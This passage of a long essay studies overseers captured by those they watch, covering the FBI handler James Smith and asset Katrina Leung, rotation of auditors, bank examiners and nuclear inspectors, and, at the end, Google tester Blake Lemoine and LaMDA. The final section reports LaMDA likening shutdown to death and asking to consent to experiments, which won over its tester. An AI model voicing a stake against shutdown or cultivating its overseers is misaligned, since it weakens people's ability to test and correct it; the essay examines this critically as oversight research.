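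The inquiry recommended closing Ashworth. The government accepted the "broad substance" of its findings, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1999), but kept the hospital open. Two chief executives had left by then, as The Independent's *Leading Article* notes. On Lawrence Ward, the hospital increased staffing on the three daily shifts from four, four and three to six, six and five, and staff began searching every patient each month. Several patients told the inquiry that the ward had become much stricter.

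## The FBI agent who handled Katrina Leung for 18 years

A *handler* is an officer who recruits, meets and directs an intelligence source, called an *asset*. Handlers have to win an asset's trust, usually over years, while still checking whether the asset is lying or working for the other side. Unlike the staff on Lawrence Ward, who drifted as a whole team, a handler can drift alone, because he often meets the asset in private and may be the only person who knows the case well.

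James J. Smith, an FBI agent in Los Angeles, handled Katrina Leung from 1982 until he retired in November 2000. Leung reported on the Chinese government, and the FBI paid her more than $1.7 million for services and expenses. Smith had an affair with her for all but the first year. From 1990, the FBI received several reports that she was giving its secrets to China, and left Smith to deal with most of them.

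After the arrests of Smith and Leung in April 2003, the FBI's director asked the Department of Justice's (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General (OIG) to find out what had gone wrong. The full report is secret, so the main public account is the unclassified summary of DOJ OIG's *Review of the FBI's Handling and Oversight of FBI Asset Katrina Leung* (2006). Investigators reviewed more than 300,000 pages and held more than 100 interviews, including long ones with Smith. The summary mentions no interview with Leung, and its account of her explanations comes mostly from Smith's notes.

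### How a suspect became a prized asset

The FBI first took an interest in Leung as a possible spy. In 1980 she moved to Los Angeles, into an apartment building the FBI called a "nest of spies", and managed a trading company suspected of sending American technology to China illegally. The FBI opened a full investigation of her in February 1981, but an inexperienced agent closed it that November without interviewing her.

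Smith reopened the case in August 1982, hoping Leung could help with an investigation in San Francisco. She talked freely, and in December he made her an asset. DOJ OIG found nothing wrong with his initial checks. He had been an agent for 12 years, and his superiors thought he needed little supervision.

The affair began in August 1983. Smith later said he was confident that Leung would not expose or blackmail him, because she had as much to lose as he did. Even if he was right, he had not considered how the affair might affect his own judgement.

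The FBI wanted Chinese intelligence to recruit Leung so that she could report on it from inside, and encouraged her to show off her FBI contacts. China's Ministry of State Security recruited her in 1984. She organised banquets for visiting officials and won the patronage of the Chinese president, Yang Shangkun. Soon after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, she travelled to China and brought back political information when almost none was getting out. The CIA praised her reports, and a Chinese defector confirmed much of what she had said.

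Smith's standing rose with Leung's, which gave him a professional reason to believe in her. He might have been slow to doubt her even without their affair. Her role also made misconduct easier to explain away, because a double agent has to give the other side some information to keep its trust, and a disclosure that looks like betrayal may be part of the job.

In the late 1980s Leung also had an occasional affair with William Cleveland, a supervisor in the FBI's San Francisco office. Smith had introduced them but did not know about the affair. Colleagues described Cleveland as very religious and devoted to the FBI. He said that Leung started the affair and never asked him for information, and he later passed a polygraph test in which he denied giving sensitive information to foreign intelligence. An agent's good reputation was evidently not a reliable sign that he would avoid becoming involved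 with an asset.

### The polygraph tests and the supervisor's question

Leung passed polygraph (lie detector) tests in September 1984 and January 1986. Examiners asked whether she had hidden contacts with Chinese intelligence, lied to the FBI about her contacts or told anyone she was cooperating with the FBI. Her affair with her handler had already begun, but none of the questions DOJ OIG describes were about their relationship.

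Leung may have answered truthfully, since the first known leaks came later, or the tests may have missed a lie. Either way, the FBI relied on the results for too long. It never tested her again while Smith was her handler, and his twice-yearly evaluations misled supervisors into thinking she had taken a recent test.

In 1984 Smith became the lead investigator in the case of Richard Miller, an FBI agent in Los Angeles who was suspected of passing secrets to Svetlana Ogorodnikova, a Soviet agent he was having an affair with. By then Smith had been sleeping with Leung for a year. He told the Justice Department's inspector general that he saw the Miller case merely as a "cautionary tale". He knew in detail how such a relationship could end but continued his own, as Denise Prell did at Clinton prison.

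During the Miller investigation, Smith told his supervisor that he was going to meet Leung. The supervisor casually asked whether he was in a "Miller-Svetlana situation". Smith denied it, and the supervisor, who trusted him, believed him. The supervisor was right to ask, but Smith was unlikely to admit a secret affair in reply to a casual question. If a second agent had attended the meetings, the supervisor could have asked that agent too.

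### The warning signs from 1987 to 1991

In late 1987 Leung asked an official at the Chinese consulate in San Francisco to call her from a public telephone, implying that she had something private to say. The FBI's Los Angeles office opened an investigation, then closed it when the agent in charge of it learned that she was an FBI asset. Her role as an asset explained why she knew the official, but not why she wanted the call kept private. Nobody recorded whether Smith had authorised the call.

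In June 1990, a much more serious report indicated that Leung had told Chinese officials about an ongoing secret technical operation, including its location, and about parts of a highly classified counterintelligence programme. A unit chief at FBI headquarters questioned Smith, who replied that Leung could not have disclosed the programme because he himself had not known about it. The unit chief accepted this and did not ask him about the technical operation. Another unit chief, who was responsible for overseeing Leung, also knew about the report and did nothing. Staff filed the messages under different headings, so almost nothing about the incident reached Leung's file.

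In April 1991 the FBI learned that Leung was using a false name to talk to her Chinese handler and had given away details of current FBI operations and investigations. Headquarters called a meeting, where an analyst advised keeping Leung because the FBI was gaining more from her than it was losing. Nobody had told the analyst about the 1990 report or the full extent of the new disclosures. The managers thought Smith needed to control Leung more firmly, but they left this to him and did not check that he had done it.

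The managers relied on Smith, whose own conduct most needed explaining. Nobody at the meeting asked how Leung had obtained the information. Smith later admitted to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that he was the source of anything she had passed on.

According to Smith's notes, he confronted Leung and she confirmed passing on classified material. She said that in 1990 China had discovered her work for the FBI and forced her to cooperate. Her account is a little odd, because the FBI had long encouraged her to advertise her contacts and had recorded that Chinese intelligence believed she was a low-level FBI source. She may have meant that China had found out how important she was. Smith told her to take a polygraph test and she refused. He reported to headquarters only that he had resolved the matter. He was more careful with her for three or four months, and then they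 went back to their old arrangement.

### The warning signs from 1992 to 2000

In March 1992 Smith took five days' leave after a work trip to London, and Leung flew over to go sightseeing with him. His supervisor surprised him by meeting him at Los Angeles airport on his return. The supervisor first told FBI investigators that she had seen both of them in the customs area, then claimed to have seen them on different days. Customs records show that they arrived on the same flight. Smith said the supervisor drove him home without mentioning Leung. She told nobody at the FBI at the time what she had seen. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that she depended on Smith too much to confront him.

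That year a source reported that China had a double agent called "Katrina" working in the FBI. An inexperienced agent left the name out of the message to headquarters, which then sent Smith and an analyst to question the source. Smith reported that the accusation concerned Leung, but he called the source a liar and a misogynist. He also argued that the description fitted his open, approved work with her. Because the two often appeared together at consulate functions, he had an innocent explanation for almost anything people said about them.

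At the end of 1995 a supervisor at headquarters, worried that Leung had turned against the United States, had an analyst review her file. The supervisor moved to another job before the analyst finished. The analyst found that Leung had not taken a polygraph in ten years and drafted an order that she take one within six months. The new supervisor believed that headquarters could not compel a field office to do something the rules did not require, and softened the order into a suggestion, which Smith ignored.

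The FBI promoted Smith to head the Los Angeles China squad in October 1996. He kept handling Leung, which was unusual for a supervisor, and consulted her as if she belonged to the squad. In 1998 he supervised an investigation into whether a defence contractor's employee was selling information to China, and he secretly briefed Leung on every aspect of it.

In spring 2000 the source behind that investigation reported that Leung worked for Chinese intelligence, had a source inside the FBI and had told China about the investigation. A section chief at headquarters, who had once been one of Smith's superiors in Los Angeles, immediately told Smith. A few months later the same source said that Leung was "in bed with" the Los Angeles office, and Smith heard about that too. The section chief said he had not suspected Smith and was unsure whether the phrase was meant literally.

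The head of counterintelligence decided in August that there was not enough to investigate. He dismissed the reports as "sources pointing fingers at each other", although Leung had not accused the source of anything. Supervisors in Los Angeles suggested giving Smith a polygraph test, but headquarters did not want to alert him that he might be under suspicion, even though its own section chief had already told him about the allegations. Smith retired in November, and the FBI could no longer compel him to take the test.

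The investigation of Leung began in May 2001. That August, the investigators still thought it unlikely that she had an espionage relationship with an FBI employee. They discovered Smith's affair with her only after gaining authority in December to use special surveillance techniques.

A summary written after the arrests makes these signs look more obvious than they were. They were spread over 13 years, staff were overworked, and a double agent is bound to attract some accusations. But the reports of 1990 and 1991 were serious even without hindsight. Managers knew that Leung had passed on classified information, and they could have asked where she got it without suspecting an affair.

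Staff turnover made the managers more dependent on Smith. Between 1990 and 1996 Leung's case had four immediate supervisors at headquarters and three in Los Angeles, and Smith became the only person who knew all of it. *Rotation*, moving an overseer to other work after a fixed time, is usually meant to prevent this sort of dependence, but the FBI moved nearly everyone except Smith.

### What the courts established

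No court found that Leung had spied for China. Prosecutors charged her with copying national defence information without authority and with intent to harm the United States or benefit a foreign country. In January 2005 a federal judge dismissed the case because Smith's plea agreement barred him from sharing further information with Leung or her lawyers, which had kept her from a witness she needed for her defence. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

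The government appealed, but Leung and the prosecutors reached an agreement before the appeal was decided. In December 2005 she pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about her relationship with Smith, including their British holiday, and to filing a false tax return that left out some of her FBI payments. She received three years' probation, community service and a $10,000 fine. She had already spent three months in jail and 18 months confined to her home.

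Prosecutors first charged Smith with gross negligence in handling defence documents. He instead pleaded guilty to making a false statement, for concealing the affair during a routine background check, and received three years' probation and a $10,000 fine. His conviction therefore did not establish that he had given Leung secrets, although he admitted to DOJ OIG that he had shared operational information with her.

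The evidence that Leung gave secrets to China is still substantial, including the FBI's reports from 1990 and 1991 and her confession in Smith's notes. But outsiders cannot examine the classified reports, and Smith had agreed to cooperate with the government. The 2006 summary treats her work for China as a fact, while DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2013) says she "allegedly" worked for it.

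### Whether Smith was won over

Smith told DOJ OIG that he kept Leung on after 1991 because he thought she was too important to lose and believed he could regain her loyalty. He said he also feared that an inquiry into her disclosures would expose the affair and end his career.

Fear for his career alone would explain his silence, but not why he later discussed an espionage investigation with her in detail. By then he was treating her as a trusted colleague, although he was supposed to keep a check on her and knew she had passed on secrets before. This fits the definition of being won over, although he may never have thought of himself as working against the FBI. He said that in 2000 he did not tell Leung about the new allegations, out of loyalty to the FBI. Only his own word supports this, but he may still have felt loyal to both Leung and the FBI.

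A handler can also be won over without romance, in ways a rule against affairs would not prevent. John Connolly, an FBI agent in Boston, handled the gangster James "Whitey" Bulger as an informant from the 1970s until 1990. They came from the same neighbourhood, and Bulger's information about the Mafia helped Connolly's career, much as Leung's reports helped Smith's. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019) notes that Bulger committed crimes including murder while he was an informant, and that he fled prosecution after his handler tipped him off. Connolly went to prison for racketeering and obstruction of justice, and a Florida jury later convicted him of murder over information he had leaked. Prosecutors also accused him of taking money from Bulger, so friendship was probably not his only motive.

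### What the Inspector General recommended

DOJ OIG made 11 recommendations in 2006. Five of them deal most directly with a handler who has become too close to an asset.

| Recommendation | Problem in the Leung case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent regularly joins meetings with the asset | Smith often met Leung alone | Open at the end of 2025 |
| A limit on how many years an agent may handle one asset, with exceptions only for good cause | Smith handled Leung for 18 years | Open at the end of 2025 |
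| A single section of the asset's file for all warning signs | Reports about Leung were scattered or missing | Open at the end of 2025 |
| Periodic reinvestigation of long-term assets | Nobody thoroughly reassessed Leung | Implemented by 2013 |
| No blanket exemptions from the handling rules | Smith could pay Leung without a witness | Implemented by 2013 |

Some of these safeguards already existed in 2006. FBI rules required two agents to witness every payment to an asset, but in April 1990 headquarters allowed Smith to pay Leung alone. He used this permission for years without renewing it. When a superior told him to apply again in 1999, he received another blanket exemption, and nobody asked why he needed it.

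DOJ OIG believes that a second agent who regularly met Smith and Leung would probably have questioned their relationship. This is plausible, but the second agent would need to be independent of the handler. After 1996, an agent from the China squad would have had to report Smith, his own boss. Cleveland, an experienced agent from another office, would not have helped either.

A single file would have let the analyst at the 1991 meeting see the previous year's report. But it would help only if somebody read it, and Smith's supervisors said they had no time to read all of Leung's reporting. The review that began in 1995 shows that a careful reader can find problems even in an incomplete file, but that finding them achieves little if the reader cannot insist on an answer.

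A time limit would have brought in a new handler whether or not anyone suspected Smith. The new handler might have asked Leung how she knew so much about FBI operations. But some assets trust only one agent, and a new handler may not know enough to judge what an asset says, so the FBI could lose useful information under a strict limit.

Most other long-running assets were probably less of a problem than Leung. After the affair came to light, the FBI began detailed reviews of its China assets, starting with the longest-running and most troublesome. By December 2005 it had finished several dozen reviews, which led to recommendations to drop fewer than 10% of the assets for problems with control or reliability. The reviews may have missed some cases, as earlier checks had missed Leung. Still, their results are a reason to replace handlers routinely without treating every long relationship as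 suspicious.

### What became of the recommendations

By October 2013 the FBI had put five of the 11 recommendations into effect, according to DOJ OIG. Besides the two in the table, it had begun keeping records of file reviews indefinitely, introduced annual ethics training and carried out counterintelligence polygraph tests. In its follow-up, the OIG looked only at whether the FBI had adopted the measures and did not check individual files to see whether agents followed them.

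The other six remained open, mostly because the FBI had done only part of what was asked. For example, it had created a place for warning signs in each source's file but had no simple way to record one type of derogatory information there. It also had not required a second agent for one category of sources, which the public summary does not name.

In September 2006 the FBI said that an agent could handle a source for only a set number of years, unless the head of the field office allowed longer based on a strong written justification. In February 2010 it said there was no limit. DOJ OIG offered to close the recommendation if the FBI went back to the earlier policy.

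The FBI later adopted something similar. By the time of the 2019 audit, an agent needed approval from the head of the field office to handle the same source for more than five years, and again every five years after that. Approval required "good cause", such as technical knowledge that another agent would lack. An FBI official compiled 37 cases from 2018 in which a source had kept the same handler for at least five years. DOJ OIG found no stated reason in eight of them. The reasons in the others were mostly the source's trust in the handler, their rapport and the value of the information. The FBI produced no evidence that anyone had ever refused a request.

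The 37 cases were not a random sample, and good rapport may be a sensible reason to keep a handler. But Smith could have given all of these reasons for keeping Leung. If an agent can extend a time limit by citing a close relationship, the limit will be weakest in the cases it is meant to catch.

### How the FBI checked its long-term sources

The same audit examined *validation*, the FBI's process for checking whether a source is credible and free of hidden influence. Justice Department guidelines require a more thorough review every five years for anyone who has been a source for more than five years. In May 2019, nearly half of these long-term sources were waiting for that review. Headquarters staff working on validation had fallen from 213 in 2010 to 29. For about a year, one agent did all the long-term reviews, and she said she had not been properly trained.

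Even when they completed a review, reviewers examined only one year of a source's file in depth and were discouraged from drawing conclusions. A review of Leung in 1995 could easily have missed the disclosures of 1990 and 1991, even if staff had filed them correctly.

FBI officials told DOJ OIG that length of service was not a useful sign of risk, and in 2015 the FBI had removed it from the scoring system used to decide which sources to review first. A reasonable argument for this is that, with so few reviewers, it might be better to examine a new source with an obvious problem than a long-term one with none. DOJ OIG replied with examples of misconduct, such as an agent entertaining a long-term source at home, but did not show that long-term sources cause more trouble than new ones.

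There is some evidence that a second look at long-term sources is worthwhile. Between February 2016 and November 2018, a joint committee of FBI and Justice Department officials reviewed 414 of them to decide whether the FBI should keep using each one. In about a third of cases, it dropped the source or attached conditions, questions or recommendations. Some of these actions were probably minor, and the committee did not review newer sources for comparison. It also did not have to review sources used in national security investigations, so it could have missed a source like Leung.

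### Where the reforms stand now

Six recommendations that DOJ OIG made after the Leung case were still open on 31 December 2025, nearly 20 years later. The FBI thinks it has done enough to close them, according to DOJ's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026). OIG has not agreed, and said it would need to research the matter because so much time had passed. Its records have listed the six as on hold since April 2013.

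The recommendation to limit a handler's years with an asset is still open even though the FBI later introduced the five-year approval rule, so an open recommendation is not necessarily one the FBI ignored. Because of the delay, nobody outside the FBI has publicly confirmed that it met all six recommendations.

The 2019 audit made another 16 recommendations, one of which called for software to make agents request and record approval after five years. *The Attorney General's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) no longer lists the audit among FBI audits with unfinished work, which suggests that OIG has closed all 16 recommendations. This does not show whether field offices now turn down any requests. Neither follow-up measured whether changing handlers prevents misconduct. Researchers have studied that question more closely in auditors.

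## Time limits for auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Rotation brings in an overseer who may question something her predecessor had stopped noticing, but who also knows less about the organisation and may miss what an experienced person would catch. The United States limits how long one person may lead a company's audit, head the supervision of a large bank or inspect a nuclear plant, so researchers can study what happens when somebody new takes over.

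### The five-year limit for audit partners

Publicly traded companies have to hire an outside accounting firm to check their accounts. A lead partner at the firm runs the audit, and a review partner checks the work. In the 1970s, after Congress investigated the industry, American accountants began to rotate lead partners, who could stay for seven years and return after two. Then the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, regulators limited both partners to five years and made them wait another five before returning, though the firm can keep the client.

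The rule is meant to keep partners from growing too close to a client's managers and to bring in someone who did not approve last year's methods. The large accounting firms supported these aims but asked for shorter breaks, arguing that knowledge of a client improves the audit.

The largest American study is Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017). They used confidential data from the body that inspects accounting firms, covering 17,903 annual audits of 3,333 companies between 2008 and 2014. Lead partners changed 3,852 times, 62% of them because of the five-year limit. For each company, they compared audits from a partner's first year through the fifth, looking for signs of poor work such as accounts that later needed correcting and faults that inspectors found.

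Almost none of these signs became more or less common the longer a partner stayed. The exception was corrections to past accounts, which companies announced more often in the two years after a change of partner. This suggests that some new partners found old mistakes. The study was large enough to detect very small changes in accruals, the entries that record income or costs before any cash moves and that managers can use to make profits look better. It was less conclusive about serious failures. The firms' own inspections found major faults in 8.8% of the audits they covered, and this share rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each year a partner stayed. The rise could be due to chance, but it is not trivial if it is real.

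New partners made up for what they didn't know by working harder. Total audit hours were higher in the first two years after a change and then fell. Fees dropped in the first year, probably because clients used the change to negotiate, and then rose. At larger clients, partners' combined hours increased in the outgoing partner's last year, apparently because the successor was already "shadowing" that partner. The later fall in hours is more likely to reflect efficiency than laxity, because audit quality stayed steady.

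In American audits, then, neither the benefit of a new partner's perspective nor the loss of the old partner's knowledge clearly outweighs the other within five years. This doesn't show that the limit is unnecessary, because it applied to every company in the study and no partner could reach a tenth year. Gipper and colleagues think the limit may be short enough to prevent a decline in audit quality. They also cite research by Fitzgerald and colleagues whose results fit the idea that partners grow too close to clients. That research covers American nonprofits, where rotation is not compulsory and firms typically change partners after seven years.

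Accounting firms also moved many partners before their five years were up. When a move had no ordinary reason, such as retirement or promotion, the partner's last audit before it was more likely to have serious problems. Firms seem to catch some poor work without waiting for the deadline. The partners who last until a fifth year may therefore be the better ones, which complicates the main result.

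### How people behave when they expect a successor

Evidence from China is more favourable to rotation. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments show what an auditor caught, which the published accounts alone do not. The researchers found better audits in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner. A new partner's fresh eyes could explain the improvement after the change. The improvement before it may occur because the departing partner takes more care, knowing that somebody else will soon read the files.

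*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), a study of loan officers' internal reports at a commercial bank, supports this explanation. The officers monitored borrowers for the bank, and they held back bad news when it reflected badly on their own ability. When they expected the bank to reassign them soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about repayment. Admitting a problem harmed an officer's career less than having a successor expose it.

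These officers were protecting their careers and were not necessarily fond of the borrowers. But an overseer who has been won over also has things to hide, and a fixed departure date could make hiding them riskier. American audit partners did not obviously respond this way, since they worked fewer hours in their final year and the quality of their audits stayed about the same. The two audit studies used different measures, however, and the American one could not measure corrections made before publication.

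The threat of a successor is weaker if the old overseer can soon come back. China lets audit partners return to a client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that partners who returned tended to treat these clients more favourably. Companies whose accounts had just needed larger corrections were also more likely to get their old partner back, which suggests that some wanted to escape a stricter replacement. A successor may also be reluctant to expose a friend. CUHK Business School describes research that questions how well rotation works in China when the incoming and outgoing auditors have close connections.

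### Rotation among bank examiners

Bank examiners are officials who check whether a bank is run safely. They give it a CAMELS rating, which covers its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can pay what it owes on time) and sensitivity to market risk. The largest banks have a team of examiners assigned to them all year. Some, known as resident examiners, work inside the bank, so they may see its managers more often than their own.

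The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that two banking regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, rotated the lead supervisors of large banks every five years. The Comptroller's office says this keeps examiners objective and broadens their experience. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), also rotated the examiners in charge of individual banks. At small banks, they could not lead more than two examinations in a row, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

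The FDIC set no time limit for the case managers who coordinate its supervision of large banks. Examiners for two banks told GAO about case managers who seemed biased, including some who held possibly inappropriate informal meetings with a bank. GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating case managers. The FDIC replied that GAO had not given enough evidence for this and had overlooked other controls, Banking Dive reports. The first objection has merit, because the interviews were anonymous and GAO did not compare long-serving case managers with newer ones. The recommendation was still open in June 2026, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

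In a different kind of rotation, set by a 1994 law, state and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank's condition does not determine which regulator examines it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), the best-known study of alternating examiners, compared the ratings that both kinds of examiner gave the same banks. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly undid this by raising them more often. Bank failure rates were also higher in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones.

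State regulators were more lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy and had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that regulators were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. The study also doesn't show that familiarity made them lenient, because it compares agencies rather than new and long-serving examiners. If an agency has a reason to be lenient, a new examiner from the same agency will probably share it.

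A drawback of alternation was that it made supervision more lenient. Before the 1994 law, both regulators supervised a bank in every period, but once they took turns, the stricter one was not always there. An organisation that has a second overseer work alongside the first may therefore get a different result from one that has them alternate.

Individual examiners also differ in strictness. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Noisy Experts?* that they could partly predict a bank's rating from who had examined it, even after allowing for the bank's condition. A harsher rating from a new examiner therefore does not prove that the old one had been won over, since the new one may be stricter with every bank.

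These chance differences could have lasting effects. The slides for *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) use the alternating schedule to study the financial crisis that began in 2007. It was close to random which regulator's turn it was to examine a bank early in the crisis, and banks identified as troubled then were more likely to receive close scrutiny throughout.

There is also evidence that closeness to a bank helps examiners learn about it. In *Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) measured how far examiners' ratings departed from what public information would predict. The departures were about 12% to 20% smaller when the bank was more than 50 miles from the regulator's office, when examiners worked off site, or when the bank's shares were publicly traded. Examiners with less private information seem to rely more on public information. A departure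 could also reflect an examiner's bias, but Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that supervision produces useful information beyond what banks disclose.

None of these studies follows the same examiner from the first year at a bank to the fifth. They support having examiners close to the bank and involving more than one agency, but they don't show whether a newcomer's fresh view outweighs what the predecessor knew.

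### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors full-time at American nuclear plants in 1978. Until then, inspectors had travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants. Resident inspectors usually live nearby and see the plant's staff every day. Congress worried that they would lose their objectivity, and the NRC limited their stay at a plant to three years. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) traces how the limit later changed.

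| Year | Maximum stay | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5 years | Moving was expensive and the NRC struggled to keep inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO warned that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | The NRC wanted objectivity, a fresh look and broader experience |
| 1998 | 7 years, as a trial | The NRC expected to save $1.75 million |

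The NRC did not base any of these changes on measurements of how inspectors' objectivity changed over time. The maximum stay was seven years in December 2022, according to NRC (2022), the same as in the trial that began as a budget cut.

The warning behind the 1984 change came from GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. GAO interviewed 21 resident inspectors, who generally said they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. Plants differ in design and procedures, so experience at other plants helps only partly. Some inspectors said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had seemed isolated, which led them to deeper problems. By these estimates, an inspector who leaves after three years has been fully effective for only one or two years, compared with five or six years for an inspector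 who leaves after seven.

GAO also expected that forced moves would make people resign. When the NRC first reassigned regional inspectors to plants, annual losses of reactor inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%. In 1983, the NRC estimated that a move cost an inspector an average of $7,700 after allowances. The inspectors GAO interviewed so had a financial reason to stress how much knowledge the NRC would lose if they moved, although their argument is still plausible.

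The NRC had found little sign that resident inspectors were losing their objectivity. It had suspended one inspector for accepting free tickets from an electricity company's employee, but he was a regional inspector who only visited plants. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and its regulator knew of no cases of lost objectivity. This evidence is weak. GAO acknowledged that the NRC had only limited ways of testing for the problem, and an inspector who gives a plant the benefit of the doubt may leave nothing for a supervisor to find.

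In written guidance, the NRC told supervisors to watch for inspectors who accept the plant's information without checking it, defend the plant against the NRC, or pass on reports without the facts that support a safety concern. Supervisors were supposed to look for a pattern rather than judge an inspector on a single incident. They also had to allow for inexperience, since a new inspector might not know how to check something. These warning signs are useful because they concern the inspector's work, so a supervisor doesn't have to guess whether the inspector likes the plant manager.

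Most inspectors were well short of the limit. In November 1997, Callan reported, ordinary resident inspectors had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13 years. These averages count only the time served so far, so completed stays were longer, but many inspectors must still have been learning their plant. In the year to September 1997, 22% of residents left the programme. The NRC had too few experienced inspectors at that point, and a stricter time limit would have made the shortage worse.

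GAO preferred measures that bring in a fresh view without replacing the inspector. Some regional offices changed an inspector's supervisor every three years, had supervisors visit monthly instead of quarterly, or sent resident inspectors to another plant for about two weeks. One inspector said it is hard to judge whether a plant is clean enough without seeing how clean other plants are. NRC (2026), a manual for inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities, requires them to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity". It also normally has a new resident inspector work alongside the departing one for about three months. This should preserve some knowledge but may also pass on the departing inspector's opinions.

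The NRC discourages its resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees. In an overhaul of its inspections, the NRC is keeping two residents at each operating plant but cutting back some other inspections. A second resident can notice when the first becomes too trusting, unless both become too trusting together, as the staff on Lawrence Ward did. Fewer visits by other inspectors would make that harder to spot. None of these measures is backed by the kind of evidence that exists for audit partners.

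### Fees, future jobs and personal attachment

None of these studies measured whether an overseer had become attached to anyone. An audit partner may be lenient because the client pays the firm, and a new partner faces the same pressure because the firm still wants the fees. A bank examiner may worry about unemployment in the state or hope for a better-paid job at a bank, and so may the examiner's successor. But a successor mostly does not inherit personal attachment. Rotation could therefore work better against attachment than the audit studies suggest, since they measure the combined effect of all these pressures. However, the benefits in China and among the loan officers may have come from fear of exposure, and an overseer who believes a favour was justified may not have that fear.

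If an AI company moved a tester to another team, it would still influence the tester's pay and career. The move might not even end the tester's contact with the model, if the tester keeps using it for other work.

The usual limits are also long compared with the time it can take to win somebody over. James J. Smith's affair with Katrina Leung began in his first year as her handler, so a five-year limit would not have prevented it, though it could have ended his control of the case 13 years earlier. A limit of less than a year would remove a nuclear inspector before he knew the plant. An AI tester may need much less time to get to know a model, in which case a shorter limit would interfere less with the work.

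## Blake Lemoine and Google's LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was a Google engineer whose job included testing LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), an unreleased chatbot, for bias. In June 2022 he argued publicly that LaMDA was a person. This is the best-known case of an overseer taking an AI system's side. It is hard to judge because Lemoine told his employer what he believed and did some of the things a conscientious tester should do.

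### From the assignment to the dismissal

Lemoine had worked at Google for seven years, mostly on search, and had moved to its Responsible AI group during the pandemic because he wanted to do work that more obviously benefited the public. In the autumn of 2021 he signed up to test whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), the Washington Post article that made the case famous. One of his tasks was to look for prejudice against particular religions, as Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022) explains.

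When Lemoine asked LaMDA about religion, its replies mentioned its rights and personhood, and he pursued the subject. In one conversation, they discussed a rule from Isaac Asimov's fiction that a robot must protect its own existence unless doing so would harm a human or break an order. Lemoine thought the rule turned robots into slaves. LaMDA asked how a butler differs from a slave, and he answered that a butler gets paid. LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine said this apparent awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole".

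LaMDA also told Lemoine that it wanted developers to ask for its consent before experimenting on it. He told TechTarget that he adopted this view and from then on spent 15 to 30 seconds asking permission before each experiment, and LaMDA agreed every time.

In April 2022 Lemoine sent top executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", about whether the model could feel or experience anything. It included a conversation in which LaMDA compared being turned off to death. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into his claims and rejected them.

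Lemoine also invited a lawyer to his house to talk to LaMDA. He insisted that he only introduced them and that LaMDA then hired the lawyer, who worked unpaid. The lawyer later backed off, according to *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022). Lemoine complained about Google's ethics to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. He also gave a US senator's office documents that he said showed religious discrimination at the company, according to a New York Times report quoted by SFist (2022).

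Google put Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 people that LaMDA was "a sweet kid" and asked them to look after it. Nobody replied. On 11 June the Washington Post published its story and Lemoine posted an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's claims and that there was "lots of evidence against" them. Silva reports in *Google fires engineer for saying its AI has a soul* that Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July for violating its employment and data security policies.

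### A system built to continue the conversation

Most AI researchers thought Lemoine had misread what LaMDA was doing. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that the one thing they could agree on was that he was wrong. LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Google also trained it on people's ratings of its replies, so that it would choose the reply likely to score highest. If a user asks such a system what it is afraid of, it may answer as a frightened character would, because that is a plausible continuation of the text.

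Lemoine's questions often invited these answers. In an exchange reproduced in WashU's *Google's 'Sentient' Chatbot Is Our Self-Deceiving Future*, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. According to the London Review of Books' *The Gospel according to LaMDA*, he repeatedly asked it for things that would show off its sentience.

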